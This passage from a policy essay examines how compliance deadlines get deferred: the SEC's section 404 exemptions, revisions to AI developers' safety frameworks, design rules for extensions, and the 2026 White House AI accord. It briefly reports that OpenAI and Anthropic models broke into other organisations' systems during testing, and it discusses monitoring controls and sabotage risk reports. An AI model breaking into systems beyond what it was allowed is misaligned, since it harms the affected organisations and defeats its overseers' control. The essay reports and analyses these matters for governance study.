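| December 2006 | 15 December 2008 | A cheaper auditing standard was on its way |
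| June 2008 | 15 December 2009 | The SEC wanted to study costs, and more guidance was due |
| October 2009 | 15 June 2010 | The study had only just appeared, and many companies might not have prepared |
| July 2010 | Never | Congress exempted smaller companies |

The first five reasons were sound when the SEC gave them. In each case, work outside the companies' control was unfinished, and that work was later completed. The new auditing standard came out in July 2007, the last guidance for auditors in January 2009, and the cost study in October 2009.

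The sixth reason was different from the earlier ones. SEC's *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports* (2009) stated that every step needed to carry out section 404 was complete. The agency postponed the duty anyway, partly because many smaller companies "may not have prepared" while they waited for the study. The previous delay had helped cause the lack of preparation that the SEC used to justify another. Of the cases so far, this one most clearly fits the argument that a first extension leads to more.

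Companies had good grounds to expect leniency. Compliance Week reported that the 2008 postponement surprised almost nobody, because the SEC's chairman had suggested it to a congressional committee six months earlier. The SEC said in *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports* (2008) that about half of the 67 people and organisations that commented opposed the delay. This split is a poor guide to opinion, since 49 of the letters came from students at one university in Wisconsin. But investors such as the Council of Institutional Investors also opposed the delay, and several commenters argued that the companies had already had enough time.

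In October 2009 the SEC called the auditor's report an important safeguard and said it did not expect to defer the requirement for smaller companies again. The SEC granted no further deferral, but a regulator cannot bind the legislature, and Congress permanently exempted these companies in the Dodd-Frank Act. The Act became law on 21 July 2010, before any of them had to file an auditor's report.

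In 2012 Congress extended the exemption to many newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC extended it to companies with less than $100 million in revenue and a public float below $700 million.

### What compliance cost

Section 404 cost companies far more than the SEC had expected. In 2003 the SEC estimated that the managers' part of the work would cost the average company about $91,000 a year. A 2005 survey of 217 companies by Financial Executives International, an association of finance directors, found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. The figures are not directly comparable, because the survey covered mostly large companies and included auditors' fees, but these differences don't explain the whole gap.

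Smaller companies paid more for audits relative to their revenue. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that among companies that had complied, those worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for those worth more than $1 billion. Much of an audit's cost is the same whatever a company's size, so small companies must spread it over less revenue.

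In its 2009 study, the SEC found that the average cost for companies subject to the auditor requirement fell 19 percent after the 2007 reforms, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. Smaller companies would therefore have saved money by waiting until 2007. Waiting longer brought less benefit, and the savings depended on larger companies complying first, because the SEC learned from their experience what was wrong with the original standard. If every company had received the same delay, the SEC would have had much less to learn from.

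The delay also had drawbacks, although they are harder to measure. The SEC acknowledged in 2009 that, without an auditor's check, managers might wrongly conclude that their controls worked, and weaknesses might go unnoticed for longer. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office reported that exempt companies had generally been more likely than others to correct accounts they had already published. Smaller companies may make more errors for other reasons, so this comparison cannot show how many of the errors an auditor would have prevented.

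### Staying small to stay exempt

An exemption with a size limit gives companies near the limit a reason not to grow. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman tested this in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009) by looking for signs that companies below the $75 million line were holding down their float. Compared with a control group, these companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and had fewer shares held by outside investors. They also reported lower earnings and published more bad news, both of which can depress a share price.

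Any one of these differences could have an innocent explanation, since small companies often have fewer good investments to make. But together they fit the incentive well, because each would help keep a company below the threshold.

In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024), Ewens, Xiao and Xu instead compared how many companies were just above and just below regulatory thresholds. If no company cared about a threshold, the two numbers would be about the same. They found a surplus of companies just below several thresholds and used its size to estimate how much companies would give up to avoid the rules. They put the combined cost of the disclosure and governance rules they studied at about 4 percent of a typical listed company's market value. The auditor's report required by section 404(b) accounts for only part of that cost.

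These studies support both sides of the debate. They show that the exemption distorted companies' behaviour, but they also suggest that complying was expensive, since a company would be unlikely to limit its growth to avoid a trivial cost.

### Whether the exemption was a mistake

A defender of the exemption can argue that the temporary delays served their purpose and that Congress ended them with an honest decision. In 2003 nobody knew what an audit of internal controls would cost, but by 2010 there was plenty of evidence. The idea had also been publicly debated for four years, since an SEC advisory committee recommended in 2006 that many smaller companies be exempted. The SEC noted in 2009 that companies already subject to all of section 404 made up the overwhelming majority of the American stock market by value, so exempting the rest left a small share of investors' money without the safeguard.

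The best reply is that the SEC reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. It had commissioned the study, reformed the standard and seen costs fall, and it still wanted smaller companies to comply from June 2010. The delays had also kept most of these companies from trying the reformed audit, so estimates of its cost to them relied heavily on companies that were larger or had volunteered.

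The defence is convincing on costs, since it is reasonable to think that a full audit was not worth the expense for the smallest companies. It is weaker as a justification for the delay before the exemption. If Congress had exempted these companies in 2006, it would have spared them four years of uncertainty, and investors would have known what to expect. Under the definition used here, the case is a lasting deferral whether or not the exemption was wise.

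### Postponements that end and postponements that do not

The number of postponements does not show whether a duty will eventually take effect. Section 404 required smaller companies to produce both a managers' report and an auditor's attestation, and the SEC postponed the two together until December 2006, when it gave them separate deadlines. The managers' report, which was cheaper, was postponed four times, from April 2005 to December 2007, and then took effect. The SEC delayed the more expensive attestation twice more, and smaller companies were eventually exempted from it.

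At first, the SEC softened even the cheaper duty, the managers' report. Until the auditor's report was due, it treated the managers' report as "furnished" rather than "filed", which protected companies from one kind of legal liability for errors in it. When the SEC postponed the auditor's report, it also extended this protection.

The SEC postponed the date for larger companies only once, by five months, and they complied from November 2004. An audit cost them less in proportion to their revenue, and investors had far more to lose if these companies escaped the requirement. Exempting them would have removed most of the safeguard, whereas a legislature could exempt smaller companies and keep nearly all of it. The members of a scheme who are easiest to excuse may therefore be the most likely to turn a delay into an exemption.

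Companies' reasons to prepare also depend on whether lawmakers or regulators use the delay to reconsider the duty itself. Colorado's lawmakers spent the delay renegotiating the act and removed its most demanding duties. The SEC spent 2008 and 2009 studying whether the auditor's report was worth its cost, so companies could reasonably wait for the answer. When a delay is only for finishing a standard, the duty is settled and a company that prepares early is unlikely to waste its money. Once the duty is in question, early preparation may be wasted, and the companies that hold off will later form a group with a strong interest in an exemption.

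The European postponement shows signs of both. Its stated purpose is to allow time to finish the standards and set up the authorities, and outsiders can check whether that happens. But industry asked for the delay as a first step towards revising the act, and Niestadt reports that the Commission plans a wider review of the combined effect of the EU's digital laws. It should become clear before December 2027 which kind of delay this is. If the standards are ready but legislators postpone the duties again because companies are not ready, the EU will have repeated what the SEC did in 2009.

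## AI companies that change the promise instead of missing the date

Some AI safety commitments are due when an event happens instead of on a set date. For example, a developer may promise to have strong security in place before it trains a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer can rewrite its own promise, and if it does so before training such a model, it never misses the deadline. Usually only its own board has to approve the change.

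### What a company can rewrite

A promise of this kind names an event, such as a model reaching a stated level of ability. It also needs a test for whether the model has reached that level, and a response that the company then owes. A company can defer the duty by changing any of these. It can raise the level so that its latest model falls short. It can keep the level but switch to a test that doesn't show the model reaching it, or run the test less often. It can also let the model reach the level but weaken the response it promised.

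A deadline tied to a calendar date is harder to dispute than one triggered by a model's capabilities, because experts can honestly disagree about whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The developer also runs most of the tests, so it can usually see before anyone else that a model is about to trigger the commitment, and revise the promise in time.

A duty tied to what models can do has one advantage over a duty tied to a date, because it begins sooner if the technology advances faster than expected. The EU's year without penalties would have lasted a year however much models improved.

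### Anthropic's three promises

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, before any other AI company had a safety framework (Anthropic, 2023). The policy ranked models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2. ASL-3, which required stricter safeguards, applied to models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree.

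Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In the preceding eight weeks, it had loosened two of the promises described below.

| Promise | September 2023 | Spring 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the next level in advance | "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" | Dropped on 31 March | No fixed list of safeguards for future levels |
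| Meet a security standard | Before training an ASL-3 model, make theft unlikely by non-state attackers and expensive for states | Sophisticated insiders excluded on 14 May | ASL-3 security stays, but protection against states becomes a recommendation to the industry |
| Pause without adequate safeguards | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Still promised, but Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival has none | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close rivals are careful |

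Anthropic promised to define the next level so that it would always have rules ready for its next model. The 2023 policy required the company to define ASL-4 capabilities, and develop tests for them, before it trained ASL-3 models. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said it would also write the ASL-4 safeguards by then.

When it dropped this promise, Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, so the rule would add needless complexity. It promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same update described some more advanced capabilities, such as substantially helping a state's weapons programme, but not the safeguards for them, so Anthropic kept only part of its original promise. The 14 May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) left the ASL-4 standards to "a future update", and in version 3.0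 Anthropic gave up on defining them. In the May version, Anthropic did promise to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. It therefore no longer had to describe them a whole level ahead and could, at worst, wait until just before training.

Anthropic changed its security standard eight days before it first applied. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the change excluded every insider who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that misuse for biological weapons would come from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It also argued that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone than through theft, and that only a few employees could steal the weights. The argument is reasonable if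 a thief keeps the model, but a thief could also publish the weights and give everyone access to an unguarded copy.

### How the promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the pause commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the company's policy. In 2023 the company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed itself to loosen the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe. A footnote explained that the existence of other companies' dangerous models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose the same risk.

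Anthropic reversed that position well before version 3.0. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace the reversal to the second version, of October 2024. In a footnote to that version, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures. It reasoned that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. If it used this exception, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

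In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until it matches them.

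Conditional promises worked in the model by Han and colleagues, but developers there dealt with one partner at a time and knew whether it had committed. Anthropic's second condition is not met if even one competitor is careless, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if others lagged. It now starts with weaker ones and raises them if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

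Anthropic also dropped a threshold for AI research just as it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed it. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing harmful goals to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the company kept only the higher of its two thresholds for AI research, which a model reaches when it could compress two years of progress into one.

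Anthropic still published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, though the old policy did not yet require one. Version 3.0 added sabotage as a category of risk.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic attributes the rewrite to "a collective action problem", because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

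In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons:

- Its thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer show that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that it is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.
- Governments have moved slowly, and the political climate has turned against regulation.
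- The safeguards for higher levels may be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. It preferred to restructure the policy openly before reaching those levels.

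Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They first criticised the rewrite but came to view it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think an honest account of its limits is better than a promise it would not keep. This is time inconsistency again, except that here the company both owes the duty and can excuse itself from it.

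They acknowledge that the position they defend has a drawback. A company that broke a clear promise to pause would attract public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, but one that reported that the risk was too high and then released the model anyway would face a much weaker reaction. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

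The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed further development only if the risk was high or lower once safeguards were in place. The second version, published in April 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical. As quoted by METR, it requires OpenAI to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a model that reaches High before deploying it, and to have safeguards for a model that reaches Critical even during development. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, one of its original four categories of risk.

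The second version lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall danger. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

A clause like this lets a careless company release a careful one from its promise without either breaking its own rules. If several developers have such clauses, each can justify lowering its safeguards by citing the last company that did. OpenAI's commitment to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's slows that decline but does not stop it, because safeguards only slightly stronger than very weak ones are still permitted. Anthropic's footnote did not contain that limit.

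Google DeepMind made a smaller wording change with a similar effect. In May 2024 it wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold, or take extra steps to keep the model below the danger level. In February 2025 it changed the wording to say that its response "may involve" such a hold. A checklist of a framework's contents can easily miss a change from "would" to "may", and in December 2025 METR still listed the company among those with conditions for halting both deployment and development.

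Meta made a blunter promise in the text METR quoted that December, saying it would "stop development" if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

### The July 2026 index

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. If they meant Meta's promise to stop development, Meta must have changed that promise within about seven months after METR quoted it.

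The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns. When the results came out, its chair, Max Tegmark, warned that companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". This bias matters more for the grades, which depend on judgement, than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing versions and which Anthropic's own documents support.

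The four companies nevertheless received the four best grades for their safety frameworks, from Anthropic's B- to Meta's C-, while the other five got a D or worse. Mistral, which has no framework on METR's list, had no promise to weaken. If critics punish companies more for weakening a promise than for never making one, the safest course for a new company is to promise very little.

### The case for revising

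Anthropic knew it was guessing when it wrote its 2023 policy. It compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it" and expected the final version of ASL-4 to look little like its early ideas. Some guesses were poor. Under the first version, a model that succeeded at half of a list of tasks related to copying itself would have moved to ASL-3. A year later, Anthropic decided that these abilities did not justify such strict safeguards and used them as a prompt for further testing instead. If it had been unable to change the rule, it would have spent effort guarding the wrong models.

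The change to the testing schedule is harder to judge. The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late, and it extended the interval to six months so that teams would not have to rush. Doubling the interval after missing a deadline looks like an excuse, but the delay did little harm, Anthropic reported it itself, and rushed tests might have missed dangerous abilities. The new policy also still required a new test whenever a model improved by a large amount.

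Anthropic also kept its central promise for ASL-3, apart from excluding insiders. It built filters to block dangerous requests, and when it could not tell whether its models had crossed the threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Williams and Freund stress that version 3.0 lowered none of the safeguards already in place. Anthropic retreated from future, more expensive safeguards, as the argument about extensions predicts.

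OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI said in August it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. At the end of that month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It had pointed out in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

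OpenAI's pause is the better evidence that thresholds still influence companies, because it followed a warning about a threshold. But both pauses came soon after the companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems, so those incidents may explain the pauses equally well. Both pauses were also short, so neither shows what a company would do if pausing for many months would let a rival overtake it, which is when a binding promise would matter most.

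A company can correct a threshold that turns out to be wrong and still promise to pause at the new one, so the need for revision does not by itself justify dropping the duty to pause. Anthropic's stronger argument is that pausing while competitors continue might make the world less safe. That is a prediction about its competitors, and new evidence about biology or testing methods cannot settle it.

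### Telling correction from deferral

Four questions help to separate a correction from a deferral.

**Did the company announce the change before the event?** A change announced months ahead gives outsiders time to object. Ideally, the company also announces it before seeing the test results, because otherwise it can choose a rule it knows its model will pass.

A failed test method or a new study is a good reason for a company to revise a threshold. The cost of complying may also be a good reason to reconsider the promise, but it is not evidence that the original threshold was wrong.

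One test of a revised commitment is whether it tightened any rules. If a company's early guesses were as likely to be too lax as too strict, four independent corrections would all loosen the rules only one time in sixteen. A run of loosening doesn't prove that the company is deferring compliance, since cautious authors may have made the original rules too strict, but it does need an explanation.

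**Did an outsider review it?** The company benefits from a looser rule, so its own view that the change is harmless carries limited weight.

| Question | Excluding insiders, May 2025 | Replacing the pause promise, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the event? | Yes, by eight days | Yes, before the higher levels |
| Justified by evidence? | An argument about likely attackers, without published data | Partly: RAND's report and unclear tests, but also a prediction about rivals |
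| Tightened anything? | No | Yes, new reporting duties |
| Reviewed by an outsider? | None named in the changelog | None named in the announcement |

The exclusion of insiders looks more like deferral. Anthropic made the change when it must have been close to deciding that ASL-3 applied, and the change only narrowed the duty. Anthropic may still have been right about the risk, but outsiders had no realistic chance to test its reasoning before the standard took effect, and the exemption had no end date.

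Version 3.0 does better on the test, although it removed much more. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskiest of those it uses internally, and explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, though these are "not hard commitments". By April 2026 it had met two of these goals. The new duties make Anthropic's decisions easier to examine, but they do not oblige it to stop. Anthropic has also dropped its general promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate, which is a lasting deferral under the definition used here, however openly the company explains it.

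Both changes are weakest on outside review. Anthropic's board approves revisions after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body. The changelog in a later copy of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July, so an outsider would have had to check a new text roughly every month. One of them, version 3.2, let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer, but Anthropic can still change the policy itself without outside review.

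## Rules that make extensions harder or easier, and the White House accord as a test

Anthropic can change its policy whenever its board agrees, while a member of the landmine treaty needs a vote of the other members to extend its deadline. Whoever drafts a commitment usually chooses between rules like these before anyone has missed a deadline.

The examples below reuse the company that has to hire an auditor. Preparing costs it 4, a penalty costs it 10, and it stops preparing once it thinks the chance of an extension is above 0.6.

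### Dates, defaults and the power to decide

A final date rules out later extensions, so a party that believes the date will hold has nothing to gain by waiting for one. It does little to speed up a party that cannot finish in time. The United States missed the chemical weapons treaty's final date and was in breach for eleven years, and the date did not visibly speed up its work. A final date should have more effect on a company that only has to write a document. It is less firm, though, if the agreement is easy to amend.

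The default rule matters most when members disagree. If a duty applies unless members act, those who want a delay need enough votes to pass one. The EU's powers over general-purpose models began on time in August 2026 partly because only a new law could have stopped them. Where a delay continues until someone ends it, the deadline's supporters need the votes instead, and South Korea's ministry can prolong its leniency by doing nothing. Making the duty the default also shortens the extensions that members agree on, as it probably did for the poorest WTO members in 2021.

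Who decides on a request can determine whether the chance of an extension is above or below the threshold. A company that decides on its own request can be sure of getting the extension. Suppose instead that ten members vote, and each approves the request with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If six votes are enough, the company gets its extension 99.8 percent of the time and has no reason to prepare. If all ten must agree, the chance falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and the company prepares. Real members talk to each other, so their votes are not independent, and unanimity lets one hostile member block an honest request. The landmine treaty requires only a majority of those voting, and 40 of the 63 states on the convention's list have had at least one extension.

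### What a party must show or pay

A company that must show it has tried to comply before getting an extension cannot avoid the whole cost of preparing by waiting. Suppose preparing costs 4 units, and the grantor gives more time only to companies that have already spent 3 of them on approaching auditors and organizing their records. Even a company certain to get an extension then saves only 1 unit. Governments that wanted to keep using methyl bromide had to justify it to specialists every year, and the approved amounts shrank. The WTO's council, by contrast, must grant a least-developed country's request for more time if the request gives reasons.

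For an audit, useful proof would include which auditors the company approached, when, and how they answered. The grantor should ask the auditors too, because a company could approach only those it knows to be busy.

Charging for extensions makes a party ask for one only when it needs the time, provided someone collects the payment. The price can also rise with each request, which allows one delay but discourages a series of them. Suppose preparing costs 4 in a normal year and 7 in a bad one, and three successive extensions cost 2, 5 and 8. A company that compares the costs year by year would buy the first extension in any year, the second only in a bad year and the third never.

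The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards works somewhat like this. A government that uses a safeguard to protect an industry from a surge in imports is supposed to compensate the exporting countries. If they cannot agree on compensation, the exporters may retaliate, but they have to wait three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard follows the rules. The government can therefore avoid both compensation and retaliation for the first three years, but may face one or the other if it keeps the safeguard longer. The agreement also limits safeguards to eight years in total, or ten for a developing country.

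### Milestones, help, publicity and law

Intermediate milestones show early that a party is behind, as the 45 percent target did for American chemical weapons. They also make small penalties useful. With a single deadline, a penalty of 2 would not persuade the company to spend 4, while a penalty of 10 would drive it away. If the work is divided into four stages that cost 1 each, with a penalty of 2 for missing any of them, the company does better to complete each stage, and the grantor can collect the penalty without expecting the company to leave. Each stage must involve real work, because a company can easily meet a milestone that requires only a plan.

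Helping parties with the costs of compliance makes waiting less attractive. The Multilateral Fund did this for developing countries that had to give up ozone-depleting chemicals. Large AI companies rarely lack money, but they may lack standards or qualified auditors, which a shared training programme could supply. Help can backfire if only late parties receive it, because it gives them a reason to stay late.

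Naming the companies that are late makes a delay more embarrassing and tells customers, investors and legislators about it. METR's list does this for the Seoul commitments, but not every late signatory has published. Publicity works on companies that care what these groups think. It can also deter companies from joining, because a company that never signs can't be named for missing a deadline.

A company loses much of the benefit of letting a promise lapse if a legal duty then takes over. The law has to be at least as demanding as the promise, or the company can still gain by abandoning the promise. xAI's revision just before California's act took effect suggests that companies pay attention to such dates. The law is a weaker deterrent if legislators are likely to postpone it, as they did in Colorado.

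These rules don't help much if the duty itself is still in dispute. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required companies to obtain an auditor's report. An expert regulator granted smaller American companies delays, publicly and with reasons, and they never had to obtain the report.

### A random sample of treaties

Famous cases are a biased guide to how states usually write agreements. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos avoided this problem by drawing her cases at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, in which governments register their treaties. Her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016) covers 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. She coded each agreement's provisions, including its duration, whether parties may suspend their duties or leave, and how they settle disputes. She also coded the problem the negotiators faced, such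 as a temptation to cheat or uncertainty about the future.

Koremenos found that states were more likely to limit an agreement's duration or include an escape clause when they could not foresee how it would turn out for them. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, first agreed to 25 years, followed by a conference to decide on an extension, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Flexibility is therefore a normal response to uncertainty, and it is poor evidence of bad faith. In an earlier article, Koremenos reported that only about half of the agreements she sampled had provisions for resolving disputes, so the Seoul commitments' lack of a procedure for missed deadlines is less unusual than it looks.

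However, evidence that states often choose limited durations does not show that they often grant themselves time before complying. When a five-year agreement expires, everyone's duties end unless the members renew them, whereas the end of a grace period is when a duty begins, unless the members extend the delay.

The texts also cannot show how often parties asked for more time, whether they got it or whether they eventually complied. Comparing compliance under treaties with and without escape clauses would not isolate the clauses' effect, because states add them to agreements they expect to find difficult. The Treaty Series contains agreements between states and international organisations, so the sample excludes promises by companies.

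### Duties tied to actions

A duty can also begin when a party acts, rather than on a set date. For example, a rule might forbid a developer from releasing a new model until an outside reviewer has examined it.

Making release conditional on a review shifts the loss from delay onto the company. Suppose a new model would earn the company 10 a month and the review costs 4. Each month without a review then costs the company 10, more than the review itself, and the grantor doesn't have to decide whether to punish the delay. This works only if someone can stop the release. If the company can release the model anyway and face a penalty afterwards, the grantor must again choose between enforcement and leniency, with the model already in use.

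American drug law has such a rule, and its history shows that the default still matters. Under an act of 1938, a company that applied to sell a new drug could generally go ahead after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Since 1962 the company has had to wait for the agency's approval. A slow or overworked reviewer therefore used to help the applicant, but now holds up useful drugs along with dangerous ones. Anyone writing an AI rule would face the same choice, and reviewers, if there were too few of them, would be under heavy pressure to approve models quickly.

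Companies can also avoid the triggering action by describing a new model as an update, offering it to a few selected customers as a preview, or using it only internally. A review required before public release can come too late to prevent break-ins during testing like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A better trigger would be the first test in which a model could reach the internet, or its first use inside the company.

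In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine the most advanced models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The law firm says the September accord appears to move in the opposite direction.

A reviewer can check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which is a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) ask who should do the review, what information the reviewer should see, how to assess compliance, how much to publish, how the findings should affect development and release, and when to hold the review. They offer three options for each question, which they call minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive.

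They warn that reviews can create security risks, cost money and damage a company's reputation, though practices from other industries can reduce these problems. The drawbacks probably grow as a review becomes more thorough. A reviewer who sees more confidential material is a more attractive target for thieves, and a report that discloses more can embarrass the company more. A minimalist review avoids much of this risk but gives outsiders less assurance.

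A scheme could start with a minimalist review and add to it later, as the ozone treaty did with its light initial duties, but it should set the date of each later step at the outset. Otherwise the minimalist review may become permanent while the company truthfully claims to have a reviewer. The timing and consequences of a review matter most for deferral, because an annual review can miss several releases and a developer can ignore findings that have no effect on release.

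### Two proposals for international agreements

Both of these 2025 proposals rely more on thresholds and conditions than on a calendar.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty that would require strict oversight of AI development above a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the developer's models, information security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A developer's duties would begin when it crossed the threshold. Governments could adopt some of the proposed measures immediately and adjust the treaty's structure as research advances.

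The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), which campaigns against building superhuman AI under present conditions, goes further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training, ban some research, and verify compliance partly by tracking AI chips. The halt would have no fixed term and would last until development could continue without catastrophic risks.

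Such a condition reverses the usual worry about extensions, which is that a party gains if its grace period never ends. During a halt, a company that wants to resume gains if someone declares the condition met too early, while a cautious government could keep the condition from ever being met. The agreement therefore needs a trusted judge of the condition more than it needs a final date.

Members can undo either design by leaving the agreement. Existing arms treaties let members leave at short notice, which is three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention and six months under the landmine treaty, though a state that leaves the landmine treaty during a war remains bound until the war ends. Three months' notice would be risky in an AI agreement if a state could assemble chips and data while still a member and start a large training run on the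 day it left. The notice period should at least be long enough for other members to see what is happening and respond.

### The White House accord gets its dates

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models and keep them from breaking into other systems, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent committee of its board to oversee the work.

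None of these had a date until 3 December, 65 days later, when officials met company representatives. The White House's statement on the meeting, as quoted in a Reuters report carried by the broadcaster CNA, set two dates.

| Commitment | Due by 31 December 2026 | Due by 31 January 2027 | Still without a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for implementing them | Minimum internal standards for them | The working controls |
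| Internal team | Form it | | Its first check of the controls |
| External auditor | Hire one | | A completed audit |
| Board committee | | Meet to review compliance | Any later meeting |

Of the four commitments, only the controls act on the models directly, and they have no deadline. By the end of January, a company could have announced how it will introduce controls and written the standards for them without putting any new control into operation. In *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, Faisal (2026) points out that there is no deadline for completing an audit either, and reports that roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks are also due in December.

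The promises vary in strength. The companies "agreed to" the December steps and "committed to" the standards. In the wording that CNA quotes, "will aim" covers only the meeting of the board committee, though Faisal applies the phrase to all the measures. A company whose committee does not meet by 31 January could therefore claim to have kept its promise, because it aimed to hold the meeting.

The order of the steps is also awkward, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before its standards are due. The two may sign a contract before anyone has settled what the auditor will check. An auditor hired early can point out weak standards, but if it helps write them, it will later be judging its own work.

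Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord has a larger gap because it does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to minor risks, and still fulfil the commitment. The objection is sound, although her firm would benefit from stricter rules. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards.

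### If a company misses a date

Faisal reports that the accord carries no clear penalties for missing a deadline, so a company that has no auditor on 1 January faces no automatic consequence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

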